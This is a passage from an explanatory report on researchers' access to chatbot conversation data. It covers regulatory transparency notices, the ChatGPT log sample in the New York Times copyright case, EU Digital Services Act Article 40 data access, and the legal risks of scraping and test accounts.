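These laws apply to public bodies, not to OpenAI, so they can't be used to obtain ordinary users' conversations. Within government, they avoid one weakness of data donation, because officials can't decline to take part. Some may still use a private account, or avoid chatbots for sensitive work once they know that journalists can request the records.

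One minister and two cities are also too few to describe government use in general. Researchers could learn more by sending the same request to a random sample of cities and counting how many hold such records.

### Sworn answers and published answers

The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to TeckNexus' *FTC Probe Targets AI Chatbot Companions*. It approved the orders 3–0 and gave the companies 45 days to respond. An official at each company had to swear to the answers, and the company had to explain any incomplete ones.

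The public may learn much less than the FTC does. The agency will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, so readers may not find out which company a figure describes. More than a year later, it appears to have published no findings.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent notices to four AI companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, about how they had protected children from July to September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* identifies which company gave each answer. None of the four had robust age checks. Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to help when a prompt referred to self-harm, and Chub AI did not check prompts for such references.

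The companies also reported how many staff worked on safety and how many reports of harmful material they had confirmed as breaches of their rules:

| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chub AI | No specific rule | 47 | No specific rule | 0 |

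These counts don't rank the services by harm. Character.AI is larger than the others, and a service with more users or a better reporting button will usually receive more reports. Chub AI's terms did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so a report of such content might not have counted as a breach.

A survey can supply some of the missing information about how many people use these services. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 5 percent had ever used Character.AI and 0.3 percent (about six children) had used Nomi. Dividing the companies' counts by these estimates would not give a rate of harm, because the counts cover users of all ages worldwide.

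eSafety also asked for the error rate of each safety tool. Chub AI had none to give, Nomi no longer recorded it or didn't know it, and Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its monitoring didn't produce an error rate but did involve measuring prevalence, precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are really harmful, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity, here the share of harmful items flagged.

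Those three measures are more useful than the one eSafety requested. If *p* is the prevalence of harmful items, *r* the recall and *c* the precision, the error rate is

*p* × (1 − *r*) + *p* × *r* × (1 − *c*) / *c*.

If 1 percent of items are harmful, a tool with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 misses 0.2 percent of all items and wrongly flags 0.8 percent, for an error rate of 1 percent. A tool that never flagged anything would have the same error rate. A regulator should therefore request precision, recall and prevalence in a future notice. eSafety did not assess how well the companies' tools worked.

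Researchers can check some of the answers with test accounts, for instance by mentioning self-harm and recording whether the chatbot suggests a helpline. They have no similar way to check the staff numbers.

They would also be testing different products from the ones in the report. Chub AI blocked Australian users while eSafety was questioning it about child protection. By early 2026, Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and ended open-ended chat there for under-18s, and Chai had stopped offering free access. These changes may protect children, but they make it harder to verify what the companies said about 2025.

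### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can give outsiders a large sample of conversations, which neither regulator has published. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The dispute is partly about whether chatbots compete unfairly with the outlets whose articles they use (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence, the news organisations asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their work.

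OpenAI said it could not readily search its stored conversations because it keeps them compressed. It and the news organisations therefore negotiated a sample, as OpenAI (2025) recounts in a court filing. The news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations themselves from a list of basic details such as dates. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the result as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excludes business and education accounts and API customers, so it doesn't represent all use of OpenAI's models.

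A sample of 20 million conversations is reasonable because the relevant ones are so rare. The news organisations and their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations related to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. The margin of error would be about 14 percent of the estimate with 200 conversations (1.96/√200) and about 6 percent with 1,200. A sample of 250,000, the size of Anthropic's election analysis, would contain only 3 to 15.

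In October 2025, the news organisations asked for the entire sample. OpenAI offered to search it for their articles and hand over the matches, and to use classifiers to describe the rest. It argued that removing names doesn't make a conversation private if it still describes someone's finances or immigration status. The users were not parties to the case and could not object. OpenAI also cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 users, one of whom two New York Times reporters identified even though AOL had removed the names.

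The news organisations suing OpenAI dismissed its privacy concern as "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Studies of donated conversations have shown that the privacy risk is real, whatever OpenAI's motives. But OpenAI's proposal would have left the plaintiffs dependent on its searches and classifiers, with no independent way to find what those tools missed.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample of 20 million conversations in November 2025 and confirmed the order in December. She reasoned that even conversations without copied articles were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on how people use ChatGPT for other purposes. She considered privacy adequately protected because the sample was a small fraction of tens of billions of conversations, identifying details were removed, and a protective order restricted use of the material.

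District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. That standard is forgiving, so the ruling means that Wang was entitled to order the full sample, but it does not require courts always to prefer conversations to totals.

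The conversations go to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, including those for a group of authors in a related case. Academics and journalists have no access. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

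### How the other side tested OpenAI's answers

Checking a company's data can take a lot of effort, as the dispute over the sample shows. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing discovery, saying they had already needed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. The first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and in January 2026 OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

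The news organisations also allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had chosen because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The replacements make up about 9 percent of the sample, and the news organisations claim they left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles on the web.

For something this rare, a gap of 9 percent can matter a great deal. Suppose that copied news text was ten times as common in the missing conversations as in the others, and that the replacements resembled the others. The true prevalence would then be

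0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.81

times the figure in the sample. The 20 million conversations would give a precise estimate that was barely more than half the true value. If the missing conversations were typical, replacing them would do no harm.

OpenAI had told the court that it had no existing way to search a large set of conversations for particular content. The news organisations say that OpenAI's own witness contradicted this in April 2026, when the court made him testify again. They say they also learned then that OpenAI already held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI has said that these came from the same pool as the sample and were not a new source of data.

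OpenAI denies obstructing the case. It replied that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion.

Little of this evidence about use has reached the public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes internal messages in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The messages show an executive's opinion but don't measure how often users read a ChatGPT answer instead of an article. The public copy of the July motion redacts the share of conversations OpenAI deleted and the findings of the news organisations' expert.

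In early November 2026, the two sides were still waiting for a ruling that could decide some or all of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The experts might present their counts in open court at a trial, but the counts may never become public if the sides settle first.

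## Legal rights of access for researchers

The news organisations suing OpenAI can read ChatGPT conversations because a judge ordered the company to hand them over. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can claim data from very large online services without suing. These are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated for the Act's strictest duties. ChatGPT became one of them on 31 August 2026. By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data under Article 40.

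### Two routes to data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that the public can already see in a service's interface, such as posts and view counts. Researchers still need a right to this data because they can't study millions of posts by opening them one at a time. They apply for access directly to the company.

Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see. To get it, a researcher must become a *vetted researcher*, approved for a particular project by a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must first consider whether public data would meet their needs, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

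| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Independent researchers who belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The coordinator in the country of the company's EU base |
| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The same, plus research on whether the company's measures against those risks work |
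| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Systemic risks are the broad categories of harm in Article 34 of the Act. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists them as the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Studies of chatbots that give voters the wrong date, or of lonely people who come to depend on a chatbot, fit these categories easily. A study of whether AI costs young programmers their jobs would be harder to justify, because the list has no economic category.

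The researchers can live anywhere, as the Weizenbaum Institute points out, but the risk has to concern the EU. The size threshold is a more serious limit, because Article 40 covers only services the Commission has designated as very large. It has designated none of the four companion apps that Australia's regulator questioned in 2025, so researchers can't use Article 40 to study them.

### From application to access

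*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data. A team applies through an online portal. Each member must prove a link to a research organisation, declare their independence from commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team also discloses its funding, describes the data it wants, and explains why the project needs them and how it will keep them secure.

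Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the researcher's country only forwards the application with an initial assessment, and the one where the company is based decides, as the European Commission explains in *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. The deciding coordinator is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). OpenAI's European company is also Irish.

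If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a *reasoned request*, which states what data to provide, how, and between which dates. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal. The company can then ask for changes on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal, though they can lead the coordinator to require stricter security.

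The first ground could matter for chatbots. OpenAI told a US court that it could not readily search its stored conversations. In Europe it would have to support such a claim with evidence, and the coordinator would consider whether the obstacle was permanent or temporary.

A company that disagrees with the coordinator's ruling can propose mediation and pay for it. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and if mediation fails, its ruling stands. The Act and the regulation set these time limits:

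| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

Together the limits come to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. The coordinator can extend the first limit if it gives reasons. A company can also go to court. According to the Irish law firm Matheson, a company that thinks a researcher has no right to any data may have to challenge the reasoned request itself, within a short deadline.

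A chatbot may run on a different model after eight months. But the regulation requires companies to supply the documentation that researchers need to understand the data, such as changelogs. With changelogs, a team could tell whether a change in the answers followed a new version, which testers outside the company often can't do otherwise.

### What counts as data

The regulation lists examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and did, the data behind recommendations, records of content moderation, and the results of A/B tests. Chatbot conversations aren't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the regulation states that the kinds of data are expected to change.

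Companies have to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Researchers may request data that a catalogue omits, but they have to guess that it exists. Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said in a keynote that the catalogues were so far underdeveloped and superficial, according to the summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this by interpreting the word as anonymised totals in categories they have chosen. If chatbot companies did the same, it would repeat OpenAI's dispute with the news organisations over whether to hand over conversations or describe them with its own classifiers. The regulation supports the researchers' side, since it explicitly mentions individual-level histories.

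Companies may also try to set the terms of access. Google tells vetted researchers to use its own "data room" and requires them to accept its terms of service. Under the regulation, a company can suggest how to provide access, but the coordinator decides. The company also can't restrict standard analytical tools in a way that hinders the research, unless the reasoned request specifies the restriction. If Google's terms contained such a restriction, a researcher would have good grounds to object.

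### A refusal and 49 applications

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes one of the first applications for access. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

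They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria: proof of vetted researcher status, independence from commercial interests, security, the justification of the data and time frames, and the plan for publishing results without exposing personal data.

At least one of these failures was a formality. All three researchers work full-time at universities, but the documents they submitted were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The other failures were more substantial. The team had used the kind of security and data plans that had won them research grants, but the regulator wanted more.

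Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure, with help from their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. The advice is sensible but favours large universities, since a small nonprofit with good questions about a chatbot may not have a lawyer available for months of correspondence with the regulator in Dublin.

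The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, which appears to be the latest official count. Most concerned social media, and AI features were among the subjects. On 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had not yet approved any application under paragraph 4.

Eighty working days from 19 May ended around 10 September, so all 49 applicants should have had a decision by the time Weller spoke, unless a coordinator had extended the deadline. Weller said that coordinators question researchers over several rounds before they consider approval, which probably explains some of the delay. Nobody outside the regulators can tell how many of the applications were weak, because the portal publishes summaries only of successful requests.

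### AlgorithmWatch's request about AI summaries

In the week the new rules took effect, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first applications, for data on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the request, which covers how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. The systemic risk is that news sites lose the visitors they need to survive.

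AlgorithmWatch had already tried to use Article 40 in February 2024 to study chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections, but the detailed rules were not ready until more than a year after the elections.

AlgorithmWatch sent the new request to Germany's coordinator and does not appear to have announced an outcome. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in early September, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this investigation. Weller's statement two weeks later makes that unlikely, and Vermeulen and Lemoine may have meant that AlgorithmWatch had applied for access.

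Regulators can get answers much faster than researchers. Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, sent Google a request for information on 26 November 2025, after newspaper publishers complained about AI Overviews. Google replied 47 days later, on 12 January 2026. By then, AlgorithmWatch had been waiting for more than 47 days and was still at the first stage of the procedure.

Google's click figures alone would not show how many visits other websites lost because of the summaries. The results of any A/B tests in which Google randomly withheld the summaries would be better evidence, and the regulation lists such results among the data researchers can request.

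### The decision against X

The Commission itself enforces the right to public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a redacted version of the decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses that version. Marsh, who is at AlgorithmWatch, and Seiling both work on improving access to data, so they are not neutral, but they quote the decision closely.

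For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and accepted none. It later mentioned only three employees who handled applications, all part-time. Its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7 percent. The published version hides most of the underlying numbers, but the smallest that give this rate are 2 acceptances out of 43 applications.

X's reasons for rejecting applications are better evidence of obstruction than its low approval rate, since many of the applications could have been poor. It turned away researchers outside the EU and steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month for the same data. It also read "systemic risk" very narrowly. For example, it could reject a team studying influence campaigns in elections around the world because the project was not exclusively about the EU.

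The Commission rejected this reading. Research only has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, and it can study how people use a service as well as how the service works. Researchers don't need to belong to an institution or live in the EU to access public data, and it is unlawful to charge them for access without offering a suitable free alternative. Under the Commission's broad reading, researchers could compare a chatbot's answers in German and Turkish, or in France and the United States, if the comparison helps to explain a risk in the EU.

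The Commission also found that X's terms, which forbade scraping, can't stop eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. Researchers don't have to ask X's permission first, because waiting for an answer could cause undue delay. X may still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher then has to show that they are eligible. The decision also doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher and disputing their eligibility in court.

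X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, so this interpretation is not final. In October 2025, the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Both companies can respond before any final decision. AliExpress, the shopping site, settled its case by making binding commitments.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

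The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. The strictest duties, including those in Article 40, apply from January 2027.

The classification is unusual but defensible. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and it allows results in any format. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* ("New EU regulation for ChatGPT raises questions"), legal scholar Mast (2026) considers ChatGPT a kind of search engine to the extent that it searches the web and uses what it finds. He expects other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users.

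It is much less clear whether the designation covers ordinary chat. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" with search and chat functions, but it had not published its full decision when Mast commented on 2 September. The user count that triggered the designation includes only people who use search. The Commission has also designated only part of a product before, covering Snapchat's social network but not its messaging.

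Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for wider coverage. Article 34 requires companies to assess risks from a service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. Even if it is not a related system, they argue, OpenAI would have to examine how the underlying model affects the information people receive.

In chat histories donated by users, only about 6 percent of ChatGPT's replies involved a web search. If Article 40 covered only replies that used search, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT cites but would miss most conversations about loneliness or self-harm.

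A strict division between search and chat would also be awkward in practice. A voter who asks ChatGPT when the election is may not know or care whether it searches the web before answering. Researchers need replies made with and without a search to find out whether searching improves accuracy. This is a strong argument for treating chat as a related system, at least where the same question can produce either kind of reply.

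OpenAI could also argue that the DSA doesn't apply to text that ChatGPT writes, because the Act regulates intermediaries, which carry or store information from other people. Before the designation, Verfassungsblog (2026) discussed whether ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, one that stores information provided by its users. PYMNTS, relaying Reuters, reports that Germany's media regulators treat AI summaries and chatbot answers as the provider's own content, which therefore lacks some of the Act's liability protections. OpenAI presumably wants to keep those protections, so it has a reason not to press this argument too far.

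Companies have so far had little success challenging their designations. Peers reports that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando lost in the General Court and have appealed, and that the pornography site Stripchat lost in October 2026. None of these cases concerned a chatbot. The Commission's evaluation of the DSA, for which it invited evidence in December 2026, will also examine the range of services the Act covers, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

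### Whether a conversation can be public data

Researchers will be able to use paragraph 12 to study data that is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface, but very little of a chatbot's data is. A conversation that only its user can open is not public on any ordinary reading of the Act. A conversation with a share link is harder to classify. Anyone can read it if the user posts the link on a public forum, but sending the link to one friend does not publish it in the same sense. Weller noted that companies and researchers disagree about which data is public even on existing platforms.

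ChatGPT's answer to a researcher's own question is a third case. Anyone can ask the question and get an answer, and no other user's privacy is at stake. But the answer doesn't exist until someone asks, so OpenAI could argue there is no data to access. If the Commission took the researchers' side, its reasoning about X would also apply to automated tests of ChatGPT's website. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to extract output automatically, and that ban could no longer bind eligible researchers in the EU. This may be paragraph 12's most useful effect on chatbot research, because it would make large audits of the consumer product less risky.

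Researchers would have to seek access to private conversations under paragraph 4. Users would not need to consent, because the regulation treats a reasoned request as a legal obligation under EU data protection law. This lets the company share personal data, including sensitive data such as health details. The researchers need their own legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and a plan to protect the people in the data.

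This would avoid the selection bias of data donation, but people would no longer choose whether to take part. Someone who told ChatGPT about an abortion or a debt could become part of a study without knowing it. A coordinator would therefore have good reason to keep such conversations in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled system where researchers can analyse data but not remove it.

### How many conversations to request

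Applicants have to show that their request is necessary and proportionate, which is difficult when the thing they want to study is rare. Suppose that a team wants to measure how often people ask ChatGPT whom to vote for, and that the true share is 0.01 percent, as Anthropic reported for US conversations with Claude. For a margin of error of 10 percent of that share, the team needs about

(1.96 / 0.10)² = 384

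relevant conversations. To find that many, it has to search a random sample of

384 / 0.0001 = 3.84 million.

A regulator is unlikely to let people read nearly 4 million private conversations. But the team could run a classifier on the whole sample inside the secure environment and read only the conversations it flags. This would show what share of them were flagged wrongly, but not how many relevant conversations the classifier missed.

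Checking random unflagged conversations would not help much. If the team read 3,000 of them and found none relevant, the upper bound on the missed share would be about 0.1 percent, ten times the share the team is trying to measure.

A looser second classifier would work better. Suppose it flags 1 percent of the sample, about 38,000 conversations, and catches almost everything relevant. If the strict classifier has missed a quarter of the 384, almost all of those 96 will be among the 38,000. The team could read a random tenth of the conversations that only the looser classifier flagged and expect to find nine or ten of them, enough for a rough correction. The team would read about 4,000 conversations instead of 3.84 million, and could explain in its application why it needed each group.

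### The AI Act and data for competitors

The EU's AI Act gives investigative powers to the Commission, not to researchers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and may appoint independent experts to do it, so outside scientists can take part only by invitation. These evaluations also examine the model rather than how it is used. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. This would help the Commission finish long investigations but would not give researchers any data to analyse.

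Competitors have a stronger claim to some usage data than researchers do. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. It issued the order under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. Google has appealed, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). If the order survives, OpenAI could receive data about Google's users to improve its product before any university receives data about either company's users to study AI's effects on society.

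### Britain, the United States and Canada

The UK has a legal basis for researcher access but has been slow to use it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make regulations that require online services to give information to researchers who study online safety. In September 2026, after a year's work, an independent taskforce on access to social media data published its final report. It concluded that researchers still face significant barriers and proposed a more secure system of access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

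Meta has agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, as part of a legal settlement that still needs a court's approval, and the British government expects similar protections in the UK. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says access is urgent because, without platform data, independent researchers will struggle to find out whether such measures work. Researchers would face the same problem if a chatbot company limited teenagers' use, but the taskforce's subject was social media, so a system built on its proposals might not cover chatbots.

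In the United States, senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have required large platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. Neither version became law. Canada's proposed Online Harms Act of 2024 would have let a new commission accredit researchers and order companies to give them data, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Both proposals were written mainly for social media, and a new bill would have to specify whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

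## Legal risks of collecting data without permission

Researchers who scrape a service or run test accounts without permission can face action from the company, a regulator, a copyright owner or a government. The EU gives eligible researchers some protection, as the Commission's decision against X shows, but most teams have no comparable protection. The table's rows on computer access, anti-circumvention and immigration describe US law.

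| Source of risk | Who can act | Against whom | What the researcher could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The company | Anyone who accepted the terms | Accounts, damages, permission to collect more |
| Computer-access law | Prosecutors, or a company with losses of at least $5,000 | Anyone who enters a system without authorization | A clean criminal record, damages |
| Data protection | Regulators and the people in the data | Whoever decides how to use the data, usually the university | The dataset, fines, compensation |
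| Copyright | Copyright owners | Anyone who copies protected work | The dataset, damages |
| Anti-circumvention | Anyone whom the bypass injures | People who bypass a digital lock or supply the tools | $200 to $2,500 per act |
| Immigration | The federal government | Noncitizens | A visa, or the right to live in the country |

### Terms of service

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its users. A company that sues for breach has to prove a loss to recover much money, but it can close an account without going to court.

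In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms forbade users from extracting output automatically. Anthropic's forbade access by bots or scripts without an API key or the company's permission. Google's forbade automated access that ignored a site's machine-readable instructions to crawlers. OpenAI and Anthropic also required accurate registration details, so a researcher who registered a test account with an invented age broke their terms. Publishing the results was less of a problem, and OpenAI said in its publication policy that it welcomed research papers about its API.

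Such terms push researchers towards the API, where the companies allow automation. Testing there carries the least legal risk but may not measure what the public sees. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants avoided the ban on automation by copying messages into the website by hand, but this takes far more work.

### Two projects that Facebook opposed

In 2020, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public library of advertisements left out much of that targeting information.

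In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop collecting data and delete what it had. The team continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertisement library and CrowdTangle. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and it cited a privacy order from the FTC. The FTC replied publicly that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. This weakened Facebook's legal justification, but Facebook could disable the accounts without one.

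AlgorithmWatch ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's terms and the GDPR, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not agreed to take part. Fearing a lawsuit it could not afford, AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July and deleted the data. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

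No court ruled on either project. In both, the volunteers had consented, and the dispute was about other people whose content appeared on the volunteers' screens. Browser extensions that save chatbot conversations raise the same problem.

### US cases on computer access and contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers asked a court to rule that they could not be prosecuted. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Act. He then dismissed the case because nothing was left to decide. Other courts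 don't have to follow the ruling, and it doesn't stop a website from suing for breach of contract.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

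The third case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, concerned a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In April 2022, the federal appeals court for the western states held that scraping pages anyone can open without logging in probably isn't access without authorization. That ruling was preliminary, and in November a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

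A platform's terms of service may apply only to scraping done while logged in. In January 2024, a California judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Researchers who collect shared conversation links or public posts can often do so without logging in. Researchers who use test accounts have to log in, because they are recording what a logged-in user sees.

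*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* is the closest of these cases to public-interest research. The nonprofit had scraped posts for reports that criticised X over hate speech and false information. X sued in 2023, blaming the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. The judge dismissed the claims in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the center for its speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which four civil liberties groups argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover losses that come only from criticism.

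X appealed. The decision depended heavily on the kind of loss X claimed, so it does not establish a right to scrape. A company that sued only to recover the cost of extra server load, or for an order to stop the scraping, might have a better chance.

Prosecution for breaking a website's terms has become unlikely. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not bring charges over a breach of terms alone, or over good-faith security research. The policy does not affect private lawsuits, and a later administration could change it.

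### Scraped search results and digital locks

Companies have recently turned to Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans people from bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi under Section 1201. SerpApi is a company of about 42 people that scrapes Google's search results and sells them.

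Google introduced a system called SearchGuard in January 2025. It tests unrecognised visitors by sending their browsers a small program. An ordinary browser runs the program without the user noticing, but most automated tools fail the test. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its automated queries as human ones and reused the solution to one test in many browsers.

PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that a California judge dismissed all of Google's claims in July 2026. She permanently barred claims over results that contain no copyrighted content. For results with a copyrighted item, such as a licensed photograph, she found that Google had not shown that SearchGuard protected the item with the copyright owner's authority. Google amended its lawsuit in August to rely on content that it licenses from Reddit and others (Search Engine Roundtable's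 *Google Amends Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Licensed Content*, 2026). The judge dismissed that version on 9 November (Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026) but gave Google 21 days to amend it (Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026).

Another federal court has let a very similar case proceed, deciding only that the allegations are plausible. Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for bypassing SearchGuard to reach Reddit posts in Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) says the court accepted SearchGuard as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely, comparing it to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else. Unlike Google in its first complaint, Reddit had described licence terms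 that required Google to protect Reddit's content.

Researchers have three reasons to follow these cases. First, hiring a scraping company may not protect them. The court in the Reddit case found it plausible that Perplexity had itself broken the law, because it set the parameters and ran the queries through SerpApi's tool. Pew's researchers, too, used a scraping service to rerun 68,879 Google searches. If a court treated every search in a study of that size as a separate violation, the damages would be between

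68,879 × $200 = $13.8 million

and

68,879 × $2,500 = $172 million.

Under the DMCA, a nonprofit educational institution doesn't owe damages if it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. This defense becomes harder to argue as these cases become better known.

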